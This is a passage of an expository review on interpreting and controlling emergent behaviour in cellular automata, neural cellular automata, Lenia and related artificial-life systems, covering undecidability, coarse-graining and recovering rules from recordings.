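# Interpreting and controlling behaviour that emerges from simple learned local rules: the evidence from artificial life

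## Learned local rules, ecosystems and soups

Artificial life is the study of growth, reproduction, evolution and other lifelike processes in computer programs and other man-made systems. One of its oldest tools is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which the same *local rule* sets each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours' states. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann developed the idea in the 1940s, while von Neumann was looking for a mathematical model of a machine that builds copies of itself. The local rule is often short enough to print on a page, but a large grid running it may produce patterns that travel, repair themselves or multiply. Researchers call this *emergent behaviour*, meaning behaviour of the whole system that nobody wrote into the local rule and that appears only when many units interact.

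For decades people wrote such rules by hand or searched for them. More recently they have also trained them with the methods used for neural networks. Some of the trained grids grow a picture from one cell, and on others several rules compete for territory. People who run such a system have the complete rule, but they still have to work out what the system will do and what would make it do something else.

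### A rule written by hand

The mathematician John Conway invented the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, which became famous in the 1970s. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three stays alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. All cells update at once.

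In the Game of Life, a horizontal row of three live cells on an otherwise empty grid becomes a column after one step and a row again after the next. In the first step, the middle cell survives because it has two live neighbours, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so both come alive. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, so it moves across the grid until it hits something, although nothing in the rule refers to motion. With enough gliders and other parts, the Game of Life can imitate a general-purpose computer.

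*ConwayNet* (2026), a paper that applies ideas from the Game of Life to artificial neural networks, describes a classical automaton's starting pattern as its software and the structures that the rule sustains as its hardware. An observer can pick out both on the grid, which the paper calls "native mechanistic interpretability". The term is fair for patterns somebody has already watched, but it is much harder to work out from the birth and survival numbers alone that gliders must exist.

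Conway's rule is one of 2^512 (roughly 10^154) possible rules for two-state cells, since a rule must give an output for each of the 2^9 = 512 possible 3 × 3 neighbourhoods (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026, *A New Kind of Network?*). That is too many to try one by one when looking for a rule that grows a particular shape, such as a lizard. One alternative is evolutionary search. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025), in *Neural cellular automata*, credit Miller with pioneering work in which evolved rules built and repaired a small French flag. The other is to write the rule as a function with adjustable parameters and have a computer change them in small steps that reduce the error.

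### One update of a neural cellular automaton

A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a cellular automaton whose update rule is a small trained neural network and whose cell states are lists of real numbers. In its shortest form the update is

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(neighbourhood of x(t))

where x(t) is a cell's state at step t and f is the network. The standard design comes from *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, who trained rules to grow small pictures from a single cell.

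Each cell's state in that design is a list of 16 numbers, called channels. Three hold the red, green and blue values shown on screen. The fourth, alpha, holds the cell's opacity and also marks whether the cell counts as part of the growing pattern. The other twelve are *hidden channels*, which are not displayed. The designers gave them no meaning, so training determines what they hold. Cells use them as memory and to signal their neighbours.

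An update begins with a step called perception. Two fixed Sobel filters, a standard tool for finding edges in photographs, run over the 3 × 3 block around each cell. One estimates the horizontal slope of each channel and the other estimates the vertical slope. The network receives the cell's own 16 numbers, the 16 horizontal slopes and the 16 vertical slopes, 48 numbers in all. It never receives the neighbours' states themselves, so two neighbourhoods with the same centre and the same slopes produce the same output.

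The network turns these 48 numbers into 128 intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest into 16 outputs, one per channel. That takes 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, and the constant terms bring the total to about 8,300 parameters. The automaton adds the outputs, which can be positive or negative, to the cell's old state. Before training, the weights of the last layer are all zero, so the rule leaves every cell unchanged.

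Two masks complete the step. The random update mask cancels each cell's change with probability one half. Mordvintsev and colleagues included it because they did not want a self-organising system to depend on a common clock, which classical automata use to update every cell together. The living mask then resets a cell to zero if no cell in its 3 × 3 block has an alpha value above 0.1. An empty grid therefore stays empty, and a pattern can spread outwards by at most one ring of cells per step.

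Growth starts from one seed cell in the middle. The target pictures were about 40 cells across, so the seed cannot affect the edge of the picture for about 20 steps, and usually longer because cells skip half their updates. Training ran the rule for 64 to 96 steps, compared the visible channels with the target, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the difference. Later versions were also trained on old and damaged patterns so that the picture would last and repair itself. Every cell uses the same parameters at every step, so a cell at the tip of the lizard's tail differs from a cell in its head only in the numbers it holds and how those numbers change across neighbouring cells.

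The rule is tiny as software. Mordvintsev and colleagues estimated that a chip running one cell would need about 10 kilobytes to store it and about 10,000 multiply-and-add operations per update. Anyone can print the parameters, but reading them is of little use. Hartl and colleagues describe learned update rules as "still largely opaque black-boxes", difficult to interpret at the level of both the parameters and the cells' interactions. A person can check why a cell in the Game of Life came alive by counting its neighbours, whereas the corresponding answer for an NCA is a sum of thousands of products over unlabelled channels.

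The random mask makes two runs from the same seed differ, but it matters mostly during training. In *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) trained ten rules with the mask and ten without it, all at the same learning rate (the size of the adjustments). All ten rules trained with the mask grew their target accurately, compared with three of the ten trained without it. Four extra attempts without the mask, at lower learning rates, also succeeded, so the mask's advantage may be specific to the original training setting. When Zuo, Shi and Liu reran the ten mask-trained rules with the mask switched off, all ten kept their target for 4,096 steps. At least for rules of this type, someone studying a finished rule can therefore often remove the randomness and get the same run from the same start every time.

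### Lenia, the continuous relative

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, took the Game of Life in another direction and made it smooth. A Lenia cell holds a number between 0 and 1, its neighbourhood is a disc that may be many cells wide, and time advances in small fractions. One update has three parts:

U = K ∗ A(t)

G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

A(t + Δt) = A(t) + Δt · G(U), clipped to the range 0 to 1

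A is the grid of cell values. The kernel K is a table of weights, usually in the shape of one or more rings, and U is the weighted sum of the values around a cell. The growth function G converts that sum into a number between −1 and 1. It is highest when U equals μ and falls on both sides at a rate set by σ. The last line adds a small portion of the growth to each cell's value and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

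Orbium, the archetypal Lenia creature, depends on a narrow growth range. *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024) gives its parameters as μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.015, so a cell grows only if its neighbourhood sum is between roughly 0.132 and 0.168. Suppose a cell holds 0.5 and Δt is 0.1. If its neighbourhood sum is exactly 0.15, growth is 1 and the cell rises to 0.6. If the sum is 0.18, growth is about −0.73 and the cell falls to about 0.43. In empty space the sum is 0 and growth is −1, but clipping keeps the cell at 0.

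Chan shows that the Game of Life is a special case, which simple arithmetic confirms. Each of the eight neighbours has weight 1 and the cell itself has weight ½, for a total of 8.5. Growth is +1 when the weighted average lies between 0.28 and 0.42, and −1 otherwise. A dead cell with three live neighbours has an average of 3/8.5 = 0.35 and comes alive. Live cells with two or three live neighbours have averages of 0.29 and 0.41 respectively, and survive. Every other combination falls outside the range, so the cell dies or stays dead.

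People choose Lenia's kernel and growth function themselves, rather than training the rule as they would an NCA's, and then look for starting patterns that last. Chan catalogued more than 400 "species" of these patterns in 18 families, many found with the help of evolutionary search. A *soliton* is a compact pattern that keeps its form as it stays in place or moves across the grid. One soliton, the orbium, glides indefinitely if left alone. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) combined an orbium with a patch of cells whose values were randomly raised and lowered. On an empty grid, such a patch fades within a few steps. Depending on the random draw, the orbium turned, dissolved, changed into a different soliton, or grew into a pattern that filled the whole grid. In dynamical systems terms, these outcomes are different *attractors*, states or repeating sets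 of states towards which the system moves from many starting points. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its *basin*, and a small patch of noise was enough to push the orbium from one basin into another. So even a rule that fits on three lines, with no hidden channels or trained weights, can produce behaviour that is hard to predict.

### One rule, several rules, or a soup

In the systems described so far, every cell runs the same rule. This makes behaviour coherent across the grid, but *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that it limits the kind of diversity found within populations in biological ecosystems. It also makes the system easier to oversee, because there is only one set of parameters to examine and it stays fixed once training stops.

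An *ecosystem* is a shared world in which several kinds of rule compete or cooperate for space or resources. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish NCA*, several NCAs, called species, share one grid. Darlow explains in *Digital Ecosystems* that every species outputs two lists of numbers at each location, an "attack" and a "defence". The simulation scores each species by how closely its attack matches the defences of the others, and converts the scores into shares of that location. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, keeps adjusting each species' parameters so that the species grows. Because the rules change while the simulation runs, which is called *online learning*, a description of a species at step 1,000 may be wrong by step 2,000. Other ecosystems change their rules by evolution. In *Coralai* (Barbieux and Canaan, 2024), for instance, organisms made of NCA cells survive,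 merge and mutate.

A *soup* is a population of small programs or neural networks that act on one another, with no goal set for the population as a whole. The members may mix freely or stay in fixed positions. In the program version, pairs of short programs run together and can overwrite each other's code. Self-replicating programs can arise this way and take over the soup. The term "neural soup" is less settled and refers to two rather different things.

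*Social Neural Network Soups with Surprise Minimization* (Zorn, Illium and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of ten networks, each with 26 weights, that rewrite each other's weights. When network N "attacks" network M, the simulation feeds M's weights into N one at a time, along with each weight's position, and N's outputs become M's new weights. A network counts as a self-replicator if, when given its own weights in this way, it outputs each one to within 0.00001. The networks need not sit on a grid. Without one, a network's neighbour is whichever partner the simulation draws at random.

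The other kind of neural soup is a world built out of neural elements. In *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, Gregor and Besse (2021) placed a small recurrent network in every cell of a grid of up to 400 × 400, or 160,000 networks. Each network can push or pull energy and chemicals across its borders. If it has enough energy, it can copy its weights, with mutations, into an empty neighbouring cell. If its energy runs too low, the simulation erases it. There is no objective function and no built-in notion of an organism, yet the runs produced two "species" that lived side by side in the same region for long periods. A smaller version with evolution switched off produced two populations that rose and fell in turn. This system could also be called an ecosystem, but the label matters less than where the rules come from and whether they can change during a run, because these determine what can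 be inspected and how long the findings stay valid.

### Grading interpretation and control

Cvjetko and colleagues describe the common problem as how to systematically control a system whose internal dynamics are "complex or only partially understood". It is always possible to run the system and watch what happens, and on a small grid this takes little compute. At 10,000 operations per cell, a 64 × 64 NCA needs about 40 million operations per step, which a modern graphics chip handles easily, but the total grows with the size of the world and the number of starting conditions tried. Interpretation and control are harder to measure. Both need tests, because otherwise almost any picture of a hidden channel can be presented as an interpretation, and almost any successful run can be presented as control.

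An interpretation gets the lowest grade if it *describes* what the system did, for example by reporting that one hidden channel of a lizard-growing NCA has high values along the outline of the body. It gets the next grade if it *predicts unseen cases*, such as what will grow from two seeds placed side by side when training used only one. It gets the highest grade if it *predicts the effect of an intervention*, meaning a deliberate change to states, rules, parameters or surroundings. If the channel really marks the outline, setting it to zero on the left flank should have a particular result there, which the interpreter should be able to name before anyone runs the test.

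The reasons for the distinctions drawn here come from research on interpreting larger neural networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a machine-translation system that gets gender wrong. The system may rely on the profession mentioned in the sentence, or it may represent gender directly. Both findings are reproducible, so describing the known cases well is not enough to choose between these explanations. They predict different results for unfamiliar sentences, and only testing those predictions can show which explanation justifies a repair.

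The order of the upper two grades is open to dispute. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) observes that researchers often test an interpretation by predicting the effect of an intervention and rarely by predicting outputs on unseen inputs, though the latter is closer to the classic scientific standard. In its experiments, the effect of removing a component on familiar inputs correlated only weakly with the effect on unfamiliar ones. An account can therefore pass the intervention test in the conditions where it was developed and fail elsewhere. Intervention still ranks highest here because anyone steering a system needs to know what a change will do, but an intervention result is stronger evidence when the conditions were also new.

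Control has three grades of its own. In the first, the system *reaches a target*, such as a picture, a direction of travel or a balance between species. In the second, it *holds the target under disturbance*. In the third, it *reaches the target in conditions not used in training*.

Neural cellular automata (NCAs) that reach a target pattern don't always keep it or repair it. Zuo and colleagues took thirty NCAs that had all passed the same accuracy test at step 96 and let them run on. By step 4,096, eight of the ten trained only to grow the picture from a seed were off target, while all twenty trained on patterns that had already formed had kept it. Half of those twenty had also met damage in training, and only they were good at repair. After the experimenters damaged the pattern, these ten removed on average 85% of the resulting error for a flower and 99% for a heart. The other ten barely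 changed the error, and in the rules trained only to grow, it increased by 46%. The test at step 96 revealed none of these differences, so a claim that a rule "holds" its target should specify for how long and under what kind of disturbance.

Mordvintsev and colleagues provide a simple example of the third grade. They rotated the two perception filters of a trained NCA, which turns every cell's sense of direction, and the rule grew a rotated version of its picture without retraining. Rules trained with only circular holes also recovered from rectangular ones. In Lenia, the controller can be a separate program that adds or removes cell activity as the simulation runs, and Cvjetko and colleagues tested theirs under update rules not used in its training. These tests vary greatly in how far the new conditions depart from the old ones. A new update rule is a larger change than a new hole shape,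 so a pass at this grade means little unless the size of the change is known.

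## Predicting behaviour without running the system

A few facts about a cellular automaton follow directly from its rule. In the lizard-growing design, for example, an empty grid stays empty and a pattern spreads by at most one ring of cells per step. For some rules, the entire future is almost as easy to work out. One such rule updates a row of 0s and 1s by setting each cell to 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbours) hold a 1, and to 0 otherwise. The same test gives a cell's state after 1,024 steps when applied to the starting states of three cells, the cell itself and the cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

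A rule of this kind gives one output for each of eight neighbourhoods, from 111 down to 000. Stephen Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules, called the *elementary rules*, by reading each rule's eight outputs as a binary number. The odd-or-even rule has outputs 10010110, so it is rule 150. Few rules allow such a large shortcut, and mathematicians have proved that there are questions about rule 110 that no general method can answer.

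### Universal rules and undecidable questions

Under rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). All other cells stay the same. Like the Game of Life, the rule is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting pattern.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) sets out the two stages of Cook's proof. One shows that a simple machine, the cyclic tag system, can simulate any computer. This machine holds a string of 0s and 1s and cycles through a fixed list of words. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. The other stage shows that rule 110 can simulate the cyclic tag system, using structures that travel along the row and collide.

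Universality limits prediction because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. If a starting pattern in the Game of Life can encode any program, with a visible event marking when it stops, then a method that always predicted whether this event would happen would also solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Rule 110 has no built-in way of stopping, so the undecidable question is slightly different. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a structure called an F will ever appear, given the middle segment of the starting row.

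These results assume unlimited space. Cook's construction also needs a row that repeats one pattern forever to the left and another forever to the right. The results are also worst-case. They rule out a method that works for *every* starting pattern, but do not show how often a randomly chosen pattern would be hard to predict.

With the Game of Life and rule 110, the rule is fixed and the starting pattern varies. *Rice Theorem for the Limit-Sets of Cellular-Automata* (Kari, 1994) proves a limit on prediction for someone choosing among rules. An automaton's *limit set* contains every configuration that can still occur arbitrarily late in a run. If it contains only the blank grid, for example, everything eventually dies out. Kari proved that every non-trivial property of limit sets, meaning one that some automata have and others lack, is undecidable. No program can take any rule as input and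 always answer correctly whether its limit set has the property.

The Rice theorem for cellular automata leaves some properties decidable. For one-dimensional rules with two states, Guillon and Richard (2010) proved in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* that there is only one exception. A program can decide whether every configuration has a predecessor, or equivalently whether the limit set contains every configuration. The theorem also covers only which configurations survive, not how the automaton moves among them. *Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (2009) points to some decidable properties of that movement.

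The difficulty remains under two definitions of the limit set that discount unusual starting points. The first, John Milnor's generic limit set, is meant to leave out atypical behaviour, but Delacourt (2021) proved in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* that every non-trivial property of this set is also undecidable. The second keeps only the patterns whose probability does not tend to zero as the system runs from a random start. Boyer, Delacourt and colleagues showed in *µ-Limit Sets of Cellular Automata from a Computational Complexity Perspective* that the problem is at least as hard for this set.

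None of this prevents a proof about one particular rule. Under rule 110, for instance, the string 01010 can never appear after the starting row. Its middle 0 must come from 000, 100 or 111, the only neighbourhoods with output 0. In each case, at least one of the string's other four cells must take the wrong value. This proof takes only a few lines to check and covers all starting rows and all later times, even though rule 110 is universal.

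### Finite grids and the cost of looking ahead

Real simulations use finite grids, on which every question about a deterministic rule's behaviour is decidable in principle. A grid of n two-state cells has 2^n possible configurations, so it must repeat one within 2^n steps and then cycle forever. Running it until the first repeat is therefore enough to determine all its later behaviour.

The guarantee that a run will eventually repeat has little practical use. An 8 × 8 grid has about 1.8 × 10^19 configurations, and a computer taking a billion steps per second would need almost 600 years to go through them. For a neural cellular automaton on a 72 × 72 grid, with 16 numbers per cell and 32 bits per number, the count of configurations has about 800,000 digits. Most runs repeat or settle far sooner, but in general nobody can predict which ones will.

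Predicting the state at a given time is easier. To find one cell of an elementary rule after t steps, a program needs to compute only the triangle of earlier cells that could have influenced it, which takes t² updates. A million steps take 10^12 updates, which is feasible. In two dimensions, the number of updates grows as t³. With enough processors, a program can update all the cells in a step at once, so it needs only t sequential rounds. Some rules, such as rule 150, need far fewer.

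Rule 110 probably doesn't allow this kind of saving. Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting t steps of it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation, so a very fast parallel method for that problem would give one for all of P. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Cook's original construction was not enough to prove P-completeness because it appeared to slow the imitated computer down exponentially. Neary and Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown.

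Griffeath and Moore (1996), in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, give an example of the same idea that can be watched on a screen. In their automaton, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and never turns off. Some seeds grow "ladders", straight strips that advance at a third of a cell per step. A ladder stops when it runs into an existing ladder. If the presence of a ladder stands for "true", ladder *a* therefore continues past the path of ladder *b* only if *a* is true and *b* is false. Combining such collisions is enough to build any logic circuit, so predicting the grid is at least as hard as evaluating circuits. Small additions to the starting pattern can also decide its fate. Griffeath and Moore report that any finite starting pattern can be made to grow forever by adding at most 28 cells, or to freeze by adding a different set of at most 28.

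*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that P-completeness limits how well neural networks can predict, because a network that computes in parallel would have to compress many sequential steps into few. The paper concludes that computing a later row of rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, which goes further than the theorem. That conclusion depends on the unproved belief that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution, and it applies only to the hardest starting rows.

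### Irreducibility, and a reply from coarse-graining

Wolfram drew a broader conclusion in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). He argued that one can always calculate what a physical system will do by simulating each step. But a prediction is itself a computation, so it is useful only if it takes less work than simulating the system. A universal system is already as powerful as any computer used to predict it, so in general no shortcut is available. Wolfram called such systems *computationally irreducible*.

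We can only conjecture how many systems are irreducible. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes: those that settle to a steady state (class 1), those that end in repeating or nested structures (class 2), those that look random (class 3), and those with localised structures that move and interact (class 4). From numerical experiments, he proposed that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible, and that irreducibility is common in nature.

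Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, answered that this assumes somebody wants every detail. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. The equivalent for an automaton is *coarse-graining*, which replaces blocks of cells by single summary cells that follow a simpler rule of their own. If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and P the map from blocks to summary cells, the requirement for blocks of N cells is

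P(N steps of f from any row) = one step of g from P(that row)

Both routes must give exactly the same answer for every starting row. Running the smaller automaton instead of the larger one then loses nothing that P preserves.

Rule 146 is a good example to work by hand because its rows look random but the check is short. The rule makes a cell 1 if its neighbourhood reads 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells. The map P turns the block 111 into 1 and the other seven blocks into 0. The coarse rule is rule 128, which makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

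Here are three steps of rule 146 from a row of five blocks. The row gets shorter because the outermost cells depend on neighbours that are not shown.

```
start    010 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 001
step 1    00 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 11
step 2     0 | 101 | 111 | 100 | 0
step 3       | 000 | 111 | 010 |
```

Applying P to the last row gives 0, 1, 0. Applying P to the starting row instead gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and one step of rule 128 then changes the middle three cells to 0, 1, 0, the same result.

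They agree for every other row too. Suppose three adjacent cells are all 1 after a step, and call the five cells they came from a, b, c, d and e. Then abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001. If abc were 001, bcd would begin with 01, and none of the three patterns does. If abc were 100, bcd would have to be 001, and then cde would begin with 01. So abc must be 111, which forces bcd and cde to be 111 too. Three 1s in a row can therefore come only from five, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. This means a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

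The result can be used to forecast what happens to solid runs of three or more 1s. New runs never form, and existing ones lose a cell at each end per step. If the longest run in the starting row has 101 cells, no three adjacent 1s will remain after 50 steps. But the forecast doesn't cover anything else on the row. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a short segment of a starting row in a way that P filters out. The effect on the detailed pattern spread without limit in space and time, while the coarse picture stayed the same.

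Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four classes. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, and they suspect that larger blocks would work for these too. The number of possible block maps limited their search. There are 65,534 non-trivial maps from blocks of four cells to a single 0 or 1, and more than four billion for blocks of five.

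The coarse-grainings behind the figure of 240 vary widely in usefulness. One for rule 110 merges two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks and keeps the other 62 distinct, which simplifies almost nothing. Another records only whether a block is 01010, the string that can never reappear, and so reduces rule 110 to a rule under which everything immediately becomes 0. The longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gives a better example, a 14-state universal automaton by Albert and Culik. Some entries in the automaton's rule table can be chosen freely, and with a suitable choice, blocks of two cells reduce it to a four-state rule in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly shows three kinds of persistent structure but omits the more complicated activity around them.

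So a universal rule can have a level at which it is predictable. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further, attributing irreducibility to our failure to find the relevant variables. The evidence doesn't go that far. The rule determines which block maps work, and those maps may not answer the question somebody cares about. For rule 110, the known answers are rather uninteresting. Neural cellular automata are harder still, because their blocks hold long lists of real numbers and nobody could search all the maps. A coarse description of such an automaton would usually have to be approximate, and would then need testing like any other interpretation.

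### What training settles in advance

Training gives us advance knowledge of a rule's behaviour that we would not have for a rule picked at random. If an NCA has learned to grow a lizard in 64 to 96 steps, we know roughly what the grid will look like at step 80, because the parameters were adjusted to produce a lizard within that range. This knowledge covers the starting points and the number of steps used in training.

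*Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata for Remote Sensing Land Cover* (2026) describes an automaton that became less accurate when run well beyond its intended 64 steps. The automaton cleans up the borders between regions on land-cover maps. Its improvement in a measure of border accuracy levelled off at 2.36 percentage points between about steps 60 and 72, then fell to 1.96 points at step 96 and 0.60 at step 128. Training had not included those later states, so nothing had constrained the automaton's behaviour in them.

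A long run was the only reliable way to find out whether Zuo and colleagues' thirty trained rules would keep their patterns. The usual way to predict this is to analyse the rule near its finished pattern and calculate how much a tiny disturbance grows in one step. If some disturbance is multiplied by more than 1, the pattern looks unstable. All thirty rules had such a disturbance, but 22 still held their target at step 4,096 and eight did not, so the calculation could not separate the two groups. Following a disturbance for 64 steps was more informative, but five rules in which it grew still kept their pattern.

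### Recovering a rule from snapshots

Sometimes an observer has recordings of a system but not its rule. Richardson, Antal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained NCAs on a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form maze-like patterns. Each NCA had two visible channels for the chemicals and six hidden ones. The training recording lasted 1,024 steps, and the test ran for 2,048 steps from a new starting state. The better rules produced patterns close to the simulation's throughout the test, so they had learned something about the chemistry rather than just memorising the recording.

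How often the recording was sampled made a large difference. NCAs trained to match every step, or every few steps, often became numerically unstable on the new starting state, which contained finer detail than anything in the recording. Matching only every 32nd step worked better. With up to about 20% noise in the data, the NCA learned the right patterns, and above 50% it produced a flat grey. Between those levels, it formed convincing patterns of the wrong type, which an observer could easily accept without the true system for comparison.

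Richardson and colleagues also found that training from different random initial weights gave different rules with the same large-scale behaviour. The recordings therefore aren't enough to identify the rule, and two rules that match every recording may behave differently in situations that weren't recorded.

For ordinary two-state automata, we can say exactly what the recordings leave undetermined. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used 262,144 rules on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap round. Each rule is a table of 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's own state and its number of live neighbours. A model was given eight frames from a rule absent from its training and had to predict the next eight, 512 cells in total.

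A transformer adapted from an earlier system predicted 99.8% of the cells correctly, but it got all 512 right in only 64% of cases. Small error rates add up across that many cells. If each cell is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, about two predictions in five contain a mistake. Guo and Liu then changed the model to store every observed situation together with what followed it. A version with only 2,600 parameters was right every time, because it looked up the current situation in the earlier frames and copied the outcome.

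No such improvement helps if the situation never occurred. Guo and Liu removed those cases from their main tests. Without this filter, about a third of the runs would have needed a table entry that the eight frames did not reveal. Longer recordings can sometimes provide the missing information indirectly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld the correct outputs for chosen neighbourhoods during training, but a wrong guess about them caused errors in visible cells two or more steps later, and the models could learn from those errors.

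Even a perfectly recovered rule only simulates the system and offers no shortcut to predicting its behaviour. Guo and Liu's accurate models generated one frame at a time, using each to produce the next, so the limits on predicting rule 110 apply to them as much as to the original automaton.

### Choosing a method

Proof is the right tool for questions about whether something always or never happens, and it is worth trying first because a proof covers every starting state and every later step. Good candidates are local questions, such as how fast anything can spread, whether an empty region stays empty, or whether a small pattern has a possible predecessor. For a two-state rule, a program can check all the neighbourhoods involved. If attempts to prove something about the distant future of a universal rule fail, there may be no proof, and it makes sense to ask about a fixed number of steps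 instead.

Coarse-graining suits questions about large features, such as whether solid regions shrink or where traffic jams form. Rule 184, a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, reduces exactly to a three-state rule that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The question should determine which summary to use. Researchers can then test whether two starting states with the same summary always lead to the same later summary. A single counterexample shows that the summary cannot follow an exact rule of its own at that block size and time step.

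Everything else needs simulated runs, including almost every question about what a trained NCA will look like at step 10,000. The runs should last as long as the system will be in use and begin from starting points like those it will encounter. In an ecosystem with online learning, the simulation also has to include the learning.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which is higher than people tend to expect. Three hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred. In the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, all twenty rules trained on already-formed patterns kept their target, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% among rules trained in the same way.

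That ceiling applies only to starts drawn in the same way as the sample, and only for the number of steps that were run. It does not cover starts chosen to make the system fail. Richardson and colleagues trained an NCA to turn one picture into a picture of a rooster, then used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to the starting picture that would ruin the result. The optimiser found starting pictures that look almost the same as the original but destroy the rooster. Random sampling would have been very unlikely to find one.

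## Reading the rule and the patterns it produces

An optimiser can find the starting picture that ruins a trained automaton's rooster, but that does not explain why the rule fails from that picture. An explanation can start from the rule or from the patterns that form on the grid. Automata with two-state cells are good for comparing these approaches, because a person can write out the whole rule and check many claims about it exactly.

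### A rule made of logic gates

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained rules that end up as ordinary digital circuits. They kept the general design of an NCA but replaced its arithmetic with logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one bit. There are 16 possible gates, including AND, which returns 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR, which returns 1 if the inputs differ.

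The designers fix the wiring in advance, and training chooses what each gate does. Because gradient descent works by small changes, the signals during training are numbers between 0 and 1, and every gate computes a weighted mixture of all 16 operations. For example, AND becomes a × b and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which give the usual answers when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. When training ends, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted operation. The finished circuit computes a cell's new bits from the old bits in its 3 × 3 block.

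The first test was the Game of Life, with one bit per cell. Miotti and colleagues trained the circuit on all 512 possible neighbourhoods, and it gave the right output for every one. Only 336 of its 3,199 gates computed anything, while the rest passed on one of their inputs unchanged. Since a cell's next state depends only on its neighbourhood, checking the 512 cases proves that the circuit matches Conway's rule on every grid and at every step, a certainty that is rare for a trained system. The circuit produced gliders on a larger grid, but they are no easier to find in the 336 gates than in Conway's birth and survival numbers.

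In the other experiments, training compared only the last frame with a target picture and did not constrain the steps in between. A lizard outline on a 20 × 20 grid needed 128 bits per cell and 577 working gates, while a small grid of coloured stripes needed 64 bits per cell and 465 gates. Nobody could check the lizard circuit exhaustively, because the nine cells of a neighbourhood hold 1,152 bits and so have 2^1152 possible states.

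The circuit for a black-and-white checkerboard was much simpler. It had 22 working gates, and only five remained after Miotti and colleagues removed those with no connection to the output. Five two-input gates can read at most ten bits, so a table of 1,024 rows would be enough to list their outputs for every possible input in one step.

These pictures are small, and Miotti and colleagues report that training becomes numerically unstable on larger tasks and needs a lot of tuning. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) adapts the gates to urban networks. It reports that the original design mainly suits regular grids and values between 0 and 1, and that even basic arithmetic is hard to express in it.

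### What a complete rule can leave unexplained

Even the checkerboard circuit behaved unexpectedly. Starting from random bits, the pattern spread from the bottom left of the grid to the top right, although nothing in the design favours a direction. Miotti and colleagues noticed this by running the circuit, which is also how they learned that it works on a much larger grid and repairs the pattern when disabled cells come back into service. Somebody could probably work out afterwards why the pattern spreads diagonally, since the circuit has only five gates, but a similar explanation for a circuit with 577 gates would be a research project.

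A complete rule table can also mislead. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that let a two-state grid store one bit. The grid starts with nearly all its cells in one state, noise keeps resetting cells at random, and the rule has to preserve the original majority. To do so, it must shrink any patch of minority cells, however large. The researchers trained small neural networks on this task and converted each into an ordinary two-state rule with a 512-entry table. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 gave a rule that worked.

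Mean-field theory is a physicist's natural starting point for analysing such a table. It treats a cell's neighbours as independent draws from the whole grid, which reduces the table to a single equation for how the average state changes. The grid should be able to retain information about its earlier state if this equation has two stable averages, but not if it has only one.

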